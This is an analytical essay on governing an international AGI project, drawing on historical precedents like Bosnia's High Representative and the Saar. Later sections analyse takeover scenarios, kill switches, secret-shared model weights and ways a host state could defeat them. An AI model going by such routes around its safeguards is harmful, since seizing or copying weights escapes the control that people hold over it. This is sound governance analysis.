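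The members could also put the full cost of a training run into a reserve before the run starts, so that no parliament could stop it halfway by withholding money. But a few governments would have to find hundreds of billions of dollars at once, and the country whose banks held the reserve could freeze it.

### Chips from a few suppliers

MacAskill's draft treaty lets members contribute "in-kind services or products", as ITER's members partly do, so the Netherlands might offer chip-making machines and South Korea memory chips. A missing share of the chips would disrupt a training run less than a missing part would disrupt a reactor. A run with eight ninths of its chips takes only about an eighth longer, while a reactor vessel with eight of its nine sectors is useless. A shortage of memory, network equipment or power is more serious, because it can leave every chip idle.

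Late delivery would hurt an AI project more than it hurts ITER. A magnet that arrives two years late still works as planned, but if new chips do twice as much work per dollar every two years, a chip shipment that late has lost half its value. A treaty that gave suppliers a fixed credit, as ITER does, would let a member deliver old chips for full credit. The authority would do better to take cash and buy chips itself, or to reduce the credit for every month of delay.

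The suppliers are also private companies. The Dutch government can stop ASML from exporting a machine by refusing a licence, but making ASML build more machines would be much harder. MacAskill suggests that governments commit to buying a very large number of chips in the future, so that Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, could expand without fear of losing money. TSMC would then be the project's most important supplier, although Taiwan would not be among the project's founders.

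A project that relied on so few companies would probably want their experts on its committees. In Tangier, the people who would have paid higher taxes voted on whether to raise them. An AI authority could make the same mistake if a chip company helped decide how many chips to order, or if the contractor helped write the safety tests for its own model. The authority would need the companies' advice, but it could take that advice in writing, publish committee members' financial interests and keep members out of votes from which they would profit.

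### Staff with two loyalties

CERN can welcome almost any physicist, but an AI project would have to vet everyone who could copy its model weights. Its members would probably begin with the security clearances their governments already issue. The host state could then control who worked there by delaying clearances or visas, and other members would suspect it of favouring its own citizens. The members could agree on a common standard and let a joint panel hear appeals. The panel would have to see intelligence files that governments dislike sharing, which is one reason MacAskill starts with the Five Eyes.

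National quotas, as in Tangier, would reassure member countries that their own people were inside the authority. But they would shrink an already small pool of talent and encourage officials to see their posts as belonging to their governments. Quotas might work better if they required people from at least three countries to hold the sensitive jobs in each team, without reserving any particular job for one country. That would make it hard for any single government to hide what a team was doing.

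Pay is another obstacle, because the leading AI companies pay their best researchers millions of dollars a year, far more than any international civil service. Hiring a company as contractor avoids this but leaves the engineers loyal to their employer. MacAskill hopes that an international project would attract people who would not work for one government and persuade them to accept strict security. Some people probably would join on those terms, but he gives no evidence of how many. A member country could also forbid its citizens to work on the project, or call them home. CERN revealed no secrets when it ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024, but a researcher who left an AI project would still know its training methods. A long paid notice period would only delay the use of those methods elsewhere.

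### Which law applies

The ITER agreement subjects the project to part of its host's law, namely French rules on nuclear safety, health and the environment. In January 2022, the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start welding the vessel until it had answered questions about radiation, the weight on the foundations and other matters. Outside control of this kind can make a project safer, but it also lets the host's officials legally stop the work, and members have to trust the officials' reasons.

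An AI project with data centres in several countries would face several such regulators. It could settle disputes with its suppliers by arbitration under the contract law of a country both sides trusted, as international businesses often do. It would have less choice about which other laws applied, such as copyright. Japan has allowed companies to train AI on copyrighted works quite freely since 2018, while the rules in other founding countries are stricter or still being decided in court. The project might therefore be sued in the UK for using a data set that was lawful in Japan.

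Export law could stop the staff from working together. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Japanese engineer in an American data centre might therefore need a US government licence to read the project's designs. Unless the treaty exempted the project's staff and Congress changed the law to match, the host could exclude a member country's engineers by not answering licence applications.

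## Limiting the authority, its head and its host state

In Danzig, the League of Nations' High Commissioner could not annul a decree or dismiss an official. Bosnia's High Representative has claimed both powers since 1997, and people he dismissed had no court to appeal to. An authority as strong as the High Representative needs limits on its power. It also needs protection from its host state, which could seize the authority's machines and use them itself.

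### How the High Representative gained his powers

The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended the war in Bosnia and left a weak central government over two largely self-governing "entities", the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation. An international High Representative was to oversee the civilian side of the peace, but he had no authority over the NATO-led troops, according to a summary published by FAS. *Bosnia Reclaiming Local Power from International Authority* points out that the part of the agreement that created his office mostly uses mild verbs, such as "monitor", "facilitate" and "report".

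However, OHR's *Annex 10* also made the High Representative the "final authority in theater" on interpreting that part of the peace agreement. For two years, the first two High Representatives negotiated with local leaders and got little done. In December 1997, the second, Carlos Westendorp, announced that he would use his authority over interpretation to make binding decisions. The Peace Implementation Council, the group of states and organisations that oversees his office, welcomed this at a meeting in Bonn. The council's *PIC Bonn Conclusions* mention interim measures when the parties cannot agree and action against officials who break their commitments, and allow unspecified "other measures" to carry out the agreement.

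In Bonn, the Council endorsed the High Representative's reading of his own mandate without amending the agreement. The mandate made his reading final, and an authority that has the final say on what its own mandate means has no clear legal limit.

Within days, Westendorp imposed a citizenship law, as the Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism* records. High Representatives also used the "Bonn powers" to introduce a common currency and common licence plates, which let people drive through the other side's territory without revealing where they came from. They imposed 69 laws or amendments in 2002, 42 in 2003 and three in the first nine months of 2004, according to the *Speech by the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, to the Venice Commission* (2004). Ashdown, a former British party leader, held the office from 2002 to 2006.

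### Dismissal without appeal

In June 2004, Ashdown dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in a single day, including the speaker of Republika Srpska's parliament and its interior minister. He blamed them for the entity's failure to arrest Radovan Karadžić, its wartime leader, whom the UN tribunal in The Hague had charged with genocide.

Such dismissals took effect at once and usually barred people from public office until the High Representative lifted the ban. Some people also lost their party posts or the use of their bank accounts. In March 2005, the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, found that the dismissals had a legitimate aim and serious grounds. But it thought it unacceptable for a political body to punish individuals without a fair hearing or review by an independent court.

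The Commission judged that the Bonn powers had benefited Bosnia overall, especially by helping refugees return. It also warned that local politicians had no reason to make painful compromises if they knew the High Representative would impose a law anyway. It wanted him to give up the powers gradually and, in the meantime, to get the consent of a panel of independent lawyers for each dismissal. However, the opinion's conclusions call the panel only "advisory", which would have left him free to overrule it.

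Ashdown had already conceded much of this. He told the Commission that no Bosnian court could review dismissals, and that each one weakened the incentive to build courts and parliaments that could hold officials to account. He defended them by arguing that elected leaders had been blocking the peace. Before 1997, militants had kept refugees from returning while diplomats negotiated, and nine years after the war Republika Srpska had arrested no war criminals. He later told Bosnia's parliament that he substantially agreed with the Commission (*Speech by the High Representative and European Union Special Representative, Paddy Ashdown*).

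His defence is a good reason for a power to remove officials quickly, but it does not justify denying them an appeal afterwards. A court could have heard their cases while they were out of office, so an appeal would not have given an official more time to protect a fugitive.

Dismissed officials challenged their dismissals in court. Bosnia's Constitutional Court would review the content of laws the High Representative imposed, but not whether he had needed to impose them. In 2006, it ruled that Bosnia had denied two dismissed men an effective remedy. The next High Representative, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, responded in March 2007 with an order barring any domestic review of his decisions. That October, the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints from officials dismissed in 2004. It reasoned that the High Representative used powers delegated by the UN Security Council,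 so Bosnia was not responsible for what he did. Because he also had diplomatic immunity, the officials had nobody to sue.

The Commission's warning about dependency is harder to confirm. Schwarz-Schilling imposed much less than Ashdown had, but local leaders did not become more willing to compromise, and reform slowed. They may have lost the habit of compromising or never wanted to compromise. The constitution gives each main ethnic group ways to block laws, so Bosnia would probably have had deadlocks without a High Representative.

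### Dodik and the vacant office

Christian Schmidt, a German politician, became High Representative in August 2021 without the Security Council's approval. The Russian news agency TASS reported that Russia, China and Republika Srpska did not recognise him (cited in Mondo's *Minić*). He still used the Bonn powers repeatedly, including to change the election rules (Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026).

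In 2023, Republika Srpska's president, Milorad Dodik, signed laws to stop the entity from publishing the High Representative's decisions and applying the Constitutional Court's rulings. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, had already annulled those laws and made it a crime to defy his decisions. In February 2025, Bosnia's state court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and barred him from office for six years. He lost his appeal in August, paid a fine instead of going to prison, and had to give up the presidency. But he still leads his party, and an ally won the election to replace him.

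Unlike the officials of 2004, Dodik got a trial and an appeal. This was an improvement, although the judges applied a law that Schmidt himself had imposed to punish people who disobeyed him.

Schmidt resigned in May 2026 and left on 1 July. The Council's Steering Board, its smaller governing group, missed its own 14 July deadline for choosing his successor. According to Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*, the United States and Italy backed an Italian diplomat whom the European members rejected, and the United States refused to support the French candidate backed by Germany and France. In early December, Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, was still acting head and said he would stay until the members agreed (N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*).

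According to the analyst Adi Ćerimagić (European Western Balkans, 2026), Crishock can use executive powers only if someone threatens the peace agreement or earlier decisions, and only with the Steering Board's explicit support. A dispute among governments has therefore restricted the office more than the courts did. This limit lets governments stop an action they dislike but gives a dismissed official no right to be heard.

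Dodik has demanded more since the October elections. In November, he said his party would join the state government only if the High Representatives' imposed decisions were annulled (Sarajevo Times' *Dodik Conditions Participation in State-Level Government*, 2026). In December, he said he would ask the state parliament to declare those decisions void, according to Oslobođenje's *Dodik postavlja uslove, traži odlazak stranih sudija i poništavanje odluka OHR-a* (2026). Republika Srpska's parliament also demanded that the three foreign judges on Bosnia's nine-member Constitutional Court resign within 30 days. It raised the possibility of suspending the state constitution, which legal experts say an entity has no power to do (N1's *Republika Srpska Assembly demands resignation of foreign judges from Bosnia's Constitutional Court*).

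### Could an AGI project become a world government?

The High Representative at least depended on foreign governments, which could refuse to back him. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might not depend on anyone. It could then become a de facto world government, even if nobody planned it.

They assume that developers can make an AGI follow a chosen set of values and instructions. Someone has to choose these, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would also decide what the AI should do when its written rules were unclear, and could change those rules. Like the High Representative, the board would have the final say on what its own mandate means.

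The next step in the argument is an intelligence explosion large enough to turn AGI quickly into superintelligence. Unless other states stopped it in time, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage its rivals. MacAskill and Hadshar call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world. Nobody could then force the project to share its power, though it could still choose to, for example by publishing the model weights.

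The project's chance of becoming a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how well the project can manage without outsiders such as chip makers. It also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state can watch it and take it over. A national project has no state above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until it shared its model weights.

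An international project would be harder to stop than a national one. Its members would have more combined military power, might control the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer rivals outside. Such a project could therefore make world government more likely, while making rule by a single country less likely. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer an international project because they are especially worried about autocracy, and the other governments could resist if one became authoritarian.

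The conclusion follows only if every step holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70 percent chance that developers can control AGI, a 30 percent chance of a large enough explosion if they can, and a 50 percent chance that other states then fail to stop the project. The chance of a world government is about 10 percent, which is high enough to plan for. Someone who puts the chance of such an explosion at 3 percent would get about 1 percent.

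The explosion is the most doubtful step. AI research may need long experiments and new chip factories, which would give competitors time to catch up. Even a superintelligence might struggle to disarm a country with nuclear submarines, since it would have to find or disable all of them before any could fire. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the whole process might stall, and argue only that nobody can yet rule out a very fast and concentrated explosion.

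The step about the board is also weaker than it looks, because the board would govern only if it could direct the AI, and the contractor's engineers or the host state might prevent it from doing so. The argument therefore applies best to whoever controls the machines.

MacAskill and Hadshar want a coalition of democracies to run the project, partly because they doubt that the United States would accept global democracy. They also argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is proportionally a much bigger gain than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. This is a reasonable way to think about how many viewpoints shape a decision, but it is little help in predicting how the coalition would treat the billions of people left out. Bosnians, for example, could not vote out the High Representative, even though most of the governments behind him were democracies.

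They also want the first arrangement to be temporary, so that people can later design a better one with AI's help. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the deadline for permanent arrangements at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. In a fast intelligence explosion, the project could gain a decisive advantage well before then and ignore the deadline.

### When the host takes the machines

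Host states have seized internationally owned property before. In July 1956, Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which had mainly British and French shareholders, twelve years before its concession was due to end. Egyptian officials occupied the company's offices on the evening of the announcement. Most of the foreign pilots left in September, but Egypt kept the ships moving without them. Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn, then withdrew under American pressure. Egypt kept the canal, and the shareholders eventually received compensation.

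In MacAskill's plan, the most powerful host would be the United States, and no other state could put that kind of pressure on it. Forethought therefore proposes three safeguards in case Washington takes over the data centres once the project has built AGI. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also divide the encrypted model weights among the founders, if technically feasible.

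Of the three safeguards, the draft treaty in the appendix includes only the division of computing power. It makes enforcement a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 percent of the equity, could veto any penalty for a seizure it carried out. Unless the founders added the other two safeguards, they would have little protection beyond the machines on their own soil.

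Those machines would help less than an even split suggests, because the United States could also take over private data centres at home. Suppose the project had ten units of computing power, five of them in the United States, and American companies had another fifteen there for their ordinary business. If the United States seized all twenty units on its soil, the other founders would have five.

### What divided weights protect

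Unlocking the weights would take two thirds of the founders, so six of the nine would have to agree and any four could refuse. MacAskill does not specify a method, but a standard one is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret key *s* and hide the key in a formula:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

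The coefficients *a*₁ to *a*₅ are random. The first founder receives the value of *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Any six values are enough to work out the whole formula, including *s*. Five values fit every possible *s* equally well, so five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing about the key. (In practice, the calculation uses a number system that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.)

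The five members of the Five Eyes would therefore be one short of the six founders needed to unlock the weights. But 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude the United States, and Washington might reject a system in which its allies could unlock the weights without its consent. Requiring the United States plus any five others would solve that problem, but it would give Washington a permanent veto over any use of the stored model.

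This system protects only stored copies, because a model has to be decrypted to run. The weights also exist in usable form during training, before anyone can divide the finished version. If the host seized the data centre while the model was being trained or run, it would not need the other founders' shares.

Some chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, which would make a running model harder to steal. But the owner of the building can tamper with the hardware. In October 2025, American researchers showed that they could defeat such protections by tapping the connection between a computer's processor and its memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, and a government would have far more money and time.

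### Who should hold the switch

A kill switch could stop a running model, but the founders would have to use it before the host state copied the model to another data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second could transfer in under three minutes. After that, the switch would turn off only the original machines and leave the copy running.

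The host might also block the signal before seizing the building. A lock that the founders had to renew regularly would avoid this problem, but engineers who could open the hardware might still defeat it.

If each founder could use the switch alone, each would have a veto. New Zealand could stop a training run that the other eight supported, or threaten to do so until it got its way on something else. The United States would formally control ordinary decisions, but any decision that needed the machines would in practice require unanimous consent.

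The founders could instead require two or more of the nine to act together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each has a 2 percent chance in any year of wanting to stop the project for a bad reason, and that after an American seizure, each of the other eight has a 50 percent chance of daring to use the switch.

| Founders needed to stop the machines | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of an attempted shutdown after a seizure |
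|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 99.6% |
| Two | 1.3% | 96% |
| Three | 0.06% | 86% |
| Four | 0.002% | 64% |

In this example, requiring two founders to agree to a shutdown prevents most wrongful shutdowns and reduces protection only slightly. The calculation assumes that the founders decide independently, but allies would react to the same events and the same American pressure, so the differences between the rows would be smaller. The founders could also let any one of them stop the machines for a day or two, and require four to agree to extend the stop. Limiting how often each founder could stop the machines alone would discourage blackmail.

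### Review without losing speed

The Bosnian dismissals suggest that an authority can often act first and face a court afterwards. This works when someone can undo the action or pay for the damage. If an AI authority wrongly stopped a training run on 100,000 chips for two weeks, and each chip rented for $2 an hour, the lost computing time would be worth about $67 million. The authority could pay that from a reserve. Nobody can take back published model weights, so a decision to publish them should wait for review.

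The review would have to be much faster than the world court was over Danzig. A standing panel of judges from several member countries, with security clearances arranged in advance, could rule within days. The host's courts could not do this, because the other members would not trust them in a dispute with the host. The treaty would also have to say that the authority does not have the final say on what its powers are. Otherwise its head could forbid the review, as Schwarz-Schilling did.

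Emergency orders need an expiry date as well. Under the Bonn text, an interim measure stays in force until Bosnia's own institutions replace it, so a measure can become permanent if they are deadlocked. Under the MIRI draft, emergency limits lapse after thirty days unless approved. This would restrain an overconfident head, but it would also let one of the two leading powers end a justified limit just by waiting. As a compromise, the judges could be allowed to extend an order for a few months if the danger still existed. Fixed terms for the head would help much less in an emergency, because a head could do serious damage in the first week.

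Publishing decisions takes little time but is a weak check on its own. The High Representative in Bosnia published his decisions on his website, but the people he dismissed could not appeal, and much of the evidence against them was confidential. An AI authority could publish its orders and legal reasons immediately and show the secret evidence to the judges.

Auditors could work continuously without delaying decisions. They should check who had access to the weights, what instructions the authority's staff gave its models, and whether the switches still worked. They would need to report directly to all the members, because a host state planning to seize the project would have reason to delay or edit their findings.

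Divided custody would slow the authority down most. If engineers found a dangerous flaw and needed the stored weights to repair it, six governments might have to agree at short notice. The founders could let a small team keep an unlocked copy for emergencies, but the host could then seize that copy. Keeping it outside the United States would protect it from the US government, but the government of the country that held it could still seize it.

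## Ending the mandate: who takes over, and when

Safeguards such as shared keys and voting rules bind the members only while the mandate lasts, so members prepare for its end well in advance. How they prepare depends on whether they know when it will end and who will take over.

### How a known ending changes behaviour

A member that keeps its promises gives up the gain from cheating in return for future cooperation. As an invented example, suppose cooperation is worth 10 units a year to a member, and cheating would bring a one-time gain of 35 but end the arrangement. With fifteen years left, cooperation is worth 150 and the member keeps its promises, but with three years left it is worth only 30 and the member cheats. If the others foresee this, they may cheat a year earlier to act before it does, which gives everyone a reason to cheat earlier still. But in laboratory games of this kind,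 people usually cooperate until fairly near the end, so a fixed end date need not ruin an arrangement from the start.

If nobody knows when the arrangement will end, no member can wait for its last years to cheat. If it has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, its expected remaining life is always about ten years, so the member in this example would never gain by cheating.

A known end date makes an arrangement easier to accept, because a state may lend for fifteen years what it would never give up permanently. The choice of successor also affects how claimants and officials behave before that date. A claimant that is sure of taking over has no need to seize anything, but one that is sure of losing will take what it can before the handover. Officials begin trying to please whoever will employ them next.

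### The Saar: fifteen years and then a vote

In 1919, France wanted to annex the Saar, a German coal-mining region on its border. President Wilson objected so strongly that he sent for his ship and considered leaving the peace conference. Under the compromise, France received the Saar's mines as compensation for French mines that German troops had destroyed. The League of Nations governed the territory as trustee for fifteen years. When Germany protested, the Allies replied that the arrangement was temporary and that the inhabitants would choose their own sovereign when it ended. The exchange appears in the Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Saar Basin (Art. 45 to 50)*, part of the US State Department's annotated Treaty of Versailles.

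Five commissioners governed the Saar by majority vote. One came from France, one from the Saar, and three from countries other than France and Germany. Like Bosnia's High Representative, they had the final say on what their mandate meant. But the League Council appointed them for only a year at a time and could dismiss them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chapter II.—Government of the territory of the Saar Basin*.

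The first chairman was Victor Rault, a former prefect of Lyon whom a speaker in Hansard's *Saar Valley and Ruhr District* called "a patriotic Frenchman". A 1950s report on the Saar for the Council of Europe lists the inhabitants' complaints. They doubted that a French civil servant could oppose his own government, and they thought the Belgian and Danish commissioners favoured France too. The first commissioner from the Saar resigned after six months over the suppression of a strike, and his successor was strongly pro-French. The Canadian member was popular but fell out with his colleagues and resigned in 1923.

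During a miners' strike in March 1923, the Commission issued a decree threatening five years in prison for anyone who spoke contemptuously of the League, the Treaty of Versailles or the Saar government. Rault was to choose the judges, and there was no appeal. After protests around the world, the Commission replaced the decree with a milder one, and in July the League Council questioned the commissioners in person. One said he had abstained because he had taken up his duties only two or three days before the vote, according to the League of Nations Official Journal (1923). The Council gave only a diplomatic rebuke, but tension in the Saar eased at once because people now believed the League could restrain the Commission.

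The League was slow to act on the other complaints. A British minister told Parliament in 1925 that the Council had found the German complaints unjustified, though he had urged Rault to govern with moderation (Hansard, 1925). Rault resigned under criticism in 1926 and was succeeded by a Canadian and then two Englishmen. The last French garrison left in 1927.

Rault's bias could do little to change the Saar's future, because the treaty had already fixed the main rules of the final vote. Voters could choose to keep the League's government, join France or join Germany. Everyone over twenty who had lived in the Saar on 28 June 1919 could vote, so neither country would gain votes by moving people in. Officials completed the voting lists in 1922, and the League kept them until 1934, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chapter III.—Plebiscite (34 to 40)*.

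As the vote approached, people acted with the end of the mandate in mind. A French association urged its government to exploit the territory until the last possible moment. Most civil servants, police and judges joined or came under heavy pressure from the Nazi-led Deutsche Front, which campaigned for union with Germany. The Commission could no longer rely on its own police to be impartial. France feared that the Nazis would seize power, but the Deutsche Front replied that it would not be so foolish as to "jeopardise their certain return to the Reich".

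In December 1934, the League sent the Saar an international force of 3,300 troops, made up of 1,500 from Britain, 1,300 from Italy, and 250 each from the Netherlands and Sweden. The vote on 13 January 1935 was calm. About 98 percent of those eligible took part. Of those, 90 percent chose Germany and almost 9 percent chose to keep the League's government. France, whose citizen had chaired the Commission for six years, received 2,124 votes, or 0.4 percent. The League Council awarded the whole territory to Germany on 17 January, and Germany took over on 1 March.

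The treaty had also provided for Germany to buy back the mines at a price set by three experts, and for France to go on buying the coal it needed. The two governments instead agreed on a price of 900 million francs, to come mostly from French banknotes that Germany would collect in the Saar when it introduced its own currency. But people moved most of their notes out of the Saar before the exchange, and Germany collected only 289 million francs in notes and other foreign money. It paid most of the rest in coal over the next five years.

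### Who gained from the handover

The League ran the vote well, with foreigners from neutral countries chairing the polling stations. Sarah Wambaugh, an American expert who advised on the vote, found little physical terror but a great deal of fear, mainly because the Deutsche Front organised boycotts of its opponents. Intimidation probably did not decide the result, since Wambaugh thought at least 95 percent would have voted for Germany if the vote had been held before Hitler came to power.

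Both governments had reason to be satisfied, since Germany recovered the territory and France was rid of a dispute it could not win. Hitler had said in 1933 that the Saar was the only territorial question between Germany and France, but a year after the handover he sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland. Most Saarlanders got the country they had voted for, but within eighteen months consumer prices in the Saar had risen by 25 to 50 percent and wages by only 7 to 15 percent.

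The losers were the people who had relied on the League for protection. Between 5,000 and 6,000 refugees from Nazi Germany had taken shelter in the Saar, and most had to flee again, according to the German Exile Archive's *Territory of the Saar Basin*. About 3,300 Saar residents also fled to France as soon as they heard the result.

The treaty of 1919 did not protect minorities in the Saar if the territory returned to Germany. JTA's *Cannot Aid Jews if Saar Goes to Reich* reported that League lawyers had concluded the Council had no right to add such protection. Germany did promise equal rights for the Saar's Jews at the League's insistence, but only for one year (JTA's *Equality for Saar Jews*, 1934). During that year, residents could also complain to a special court about reprisals over the vote, according to *Safety in the Saar*, a newspaper report of January 1935.

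More than half of the Saar's roughly 5,000 Jews had left before the guarantee expired, so the Council of Europe's report overstates the protection this court gave when it says the court prevented persecution while it lasted. The Nazi commissioner, Josef Bürckel, publicly promised that no Jews would remain by March 1936, when the League's protection ended (JTA's *No Jews in Saar by March Buerckel Promises*).

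The ballot also gave Saarlanders no way to vote to rejoin Germany after Hitler, an option many of his opponents might have wanted. If the League had kept the territory, Germany would have had to give up its sovereignty there, and the treaty did not provide for another vote. A right to postpone the decision for five years would at least have let voters wait, although a majority would probably still have voted to return at once.

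### Eastern Slavonia: a known successor and a staged exit

In Eastern Slavonia, the successor to the UN administration was known from the start. Croatia refused to accept the Dayton peace agreement until it had a settlement for this Serb-held region, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *United Nations Transitional Administration for Eastern Slavonia, Baranja and Western Sirmium (UNTAES)*. In November 1995, Croatia and local Serb leaders agreed that the UN would govern the region for twelve months and then return it to Croatia. Either side could ask for an extension to two years.

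The UN sent 5,000 troops and put a single administrator, the American general Jacques Paul Klein, in charge of soldiers and civilians. Within about five months, the local Serb army had given up its heavy weapons, including 93 tanks. In May 1996, the Croatian news agency Hina reported that Klein was already saying the mandate would have to last another year, and the UN ended up using the full two years.

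The UN left in stages. It held local elections in April 1997, in which a new Serb party won a majority in 11 of 28 municipalities. It then gradually transferred civil administration to Croatia and cut its troops to fewer than 800 by November. After the mandate ended in January 1998, 180 police monitors stayed for up to nine more months. UN Peacekeeping's *Brief Chronology* lists these steps.

At a meeting in May 1998, senior UN officials called the mission one of the most successful in the organisation's history, according to Hina. They were judging their own work, but the region did change hands without a war. The drawback of a fixed end date was that Croatia had only to wait for the UN to leave. The Secretary-General reported in December 1997 that Croatia had not fully carried out its commitments, and the UN left six weeks later anyway. Many Serbs moved away in the years after the handover.

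### West New Guinea: the territory first, the choice later

When Indonesia became independent, the Netherlands kept the western half of New Guinea, which Indonesia also claimed. In 1962, Indonesia sent in soldiers, and the United States, which feared losing Indonesia to the Soviet side, pressed the Dutch to give way. Under an agreement of August 1962, the UN took over the territory in October and handed it to Indonesia on 1 May 1963, the earliest date the agreement allowed. About 1,500 Pakistani troops kept order under UN command. The period of UN administration let the Dutch leave without surrendering the territory directly to Indonesia.

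The agreement also promised the inhabitants a choice, before the end of 1969, between staying with Indonesia and leaving it. All adults were to be eligible to take part. By 1969 Indonesia had governed them for six years and had granted an American company the right to mine copper in the territory. Instead of holding a general vote, Indonesian officials had just over a thousand representatives chosen for a population of about 800,000. The representatives declared unanimously, in public meetings, that they wished to stay.

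Indonesia argued that the Papuans were too undeveloped for a system of one vote each. *From Danzig to East Timor and Beyond* cites several critics, including the legal scholar Michla Pomerance, who wrote an article on this "argument of 'primitiveness'". Most later scholars regard the vote as a sham. The UN had a small team in the territory, but it could only advise. The General Assembly took note of the result without explicitly endorsing it.

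The order of events explains much of the difference from the Saar, where the League still governed and had its own troops on the streets when people voted. Indonesia already controlled West New Guinea when it organised the vote there, and would have lost the territory if the vote had been fair.

### Kosovo: an open question

In June 1999, after NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, Yugoslav forces left Kosovo and the UN took over. *The Administration of Kosovo and East-Timor by the International Community* (Ruffert, 2001) calls this direct administration by the international community. Security Council resolution 1244 provided for substantial autonomy for Kosovo within Yugoslavia and a political process to determine its future status. It did not specify what that status would be or when it would be decided.

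This vagueness about Kosovo's final status helped to end the war, because Yugoslavia would hardly have accepted a promise of independence and the Kosovo Albanians would have rejected a permanent return to Serbian rule. But it later turned ordinary administration into a dispute over that status. Serbia paid for separate schools and clinics in Serb areas, and many Serbs boycotted the new institutions. The UN struggled to privatise companies because nobody could be sure who owned them.

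From 2002, UN policy was that Kosovo should meet standards of democracy and minority rights before talks on its status began. In March 2004, crowds attacked Serbs and UN property, and nineteen people died. The talks began less than two years later, although Kosovo had not met all the standards. The violence seemed to have brought the talks forward. In 2007, Russia blocked a UN envoy's plan for supervised independence. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and many states, including Serbia, Russia and China, still do not recognise it.

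### What a fixed end contributes

The orderly handovers had other things in common besides an agreed end, so two more cases help to separate the influences. In 1933, Colombia and Peru gave the League's commission in Leticia at most a year. In 1991, the UN planned a vote on Western Sahara's future for January 1992, but Morocco and the independence movement could not agree on who could take part.

| Case | End set in advance | Force | Did the states that mattered agree? | Outcome |
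|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leticia | Within a year | A small Colombian guard under League orders | Yes | Colombia took over on time |
| Saar | A vote after fifteen years | 3,300 for the vote | Yes, to accept the result | Germany took over on time |
| West New Guinea | From May 1963 | About 1,500 | Yes | Indonesia took over on time and later controlled the vote |
| Eastern Slavonia | Within two years | 5,000 | Yes | Croatia took over on time |
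| Western Sahara | A vote in January 1992 | Mainly observers | No | The vote has never taken place |
| Kosovo | None | About 50,000 at first | No | Its status is still in dispute |

Agreement among the states that mattered separates the successes from the failures better than any other factor. Leticia changed hands peacefully with almost no force, while Kosovo's status stayed in dispute despite ten times as many troops as Eastern Slavonia had. Western Sahara had a date for a vote but no agreement, and the vote did not take place on that date. Force was still useful, since it disarmed the Serb army in Eastern Slavonia and probably made Hitler's opponents in the Saar safer on voting day.

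A set date may also have encouraged restraint. The Deutsche Front told its followers to avoid incidents during the vote so that nobody could later declare it invalid. The Nazis in Danzig had no scheduled return to wait for, and so no similar reason for restraint. But the Deutsche Front was also sure it would win. In all four orderly handovers, the territory went on the set date to a claimant that nobody strong was still prepared to resist. None of these cases shows that a date can make a powerful state give up something it wants to keep, which renegotiating an AI project might require of the leading state.

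### What an AI project would leave behind

A territory has one government at a time, so handing it over mostly means replacing the people in charge. But an AI project would leave behind several kinds of property and power, which could go to different successors.

| What remains | What makes it hard to hand over | A rule the members could agree on in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone can copy them, and nobody can use a tenth of a model | One named custodian, or deletion in front of inspectors |
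| Chips | They lose value while the members argue | A quick sale among the members |
| Data centres | The host controls the land and the power supply | The host pays a price set by outside experts, and the others may rent computing time |
| Patents | One buyer could shut out everyone else | A permanent licence for every member |
| Staff knowledge | People take it with them | A paid notice period, and pensions from an independent fund |
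| The power to license training runs | If it lapses, the members can start to race | An inspection agency keeps it until the members decide otherwise |

Under MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, the project would own its models and other intellectual property. A two-thirds vote could transfer that property, and the right to profit from it, to a private company. The draft does not specify who would receive these assets if the project closed.

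The arrangements for the Saar mines offer a partial model for data centres. The host would buy the buildings, as Germany bought the mines, and the other members would keep a right to computing time at a fair price, as France kept a right to coal. An early draft of the Treaty of Versailles would have given France the territory permanently if Germany had not paid within six months. The final text dropped this penalty, perhaps because a missed payment would have overturned the vote. An AI treaty would need a milder remedy for late payment, such as letting the other members use the machines for free until the host paid.

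The weights are more like the Saar's banknotes, because people can move them before the official exchange. If the members expected the project to close in a year, each would have reason to copy the weights while it still could. Giving each of the nine founders a copy would remove that reason, but it would also give thieves nine places to steal from. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen in any year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 9 percent a year. A single custodian would reduce the risk of theft, but the arrangement would work only if the members trusted it.

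Wambaugh reported that the Saar's civil servants risked their jobs and pensions if they defied the Deutsche Front. The project's engineers may face similar pressure. If everyone expects one country or company to inherit the project, staff may start doing favours for that successor early, such as secretly copying training methods or weakening a safety rule. A pension that no successor can cancel would protect honest staff, but it would not stop someone who hoped the successor would give them a better job.

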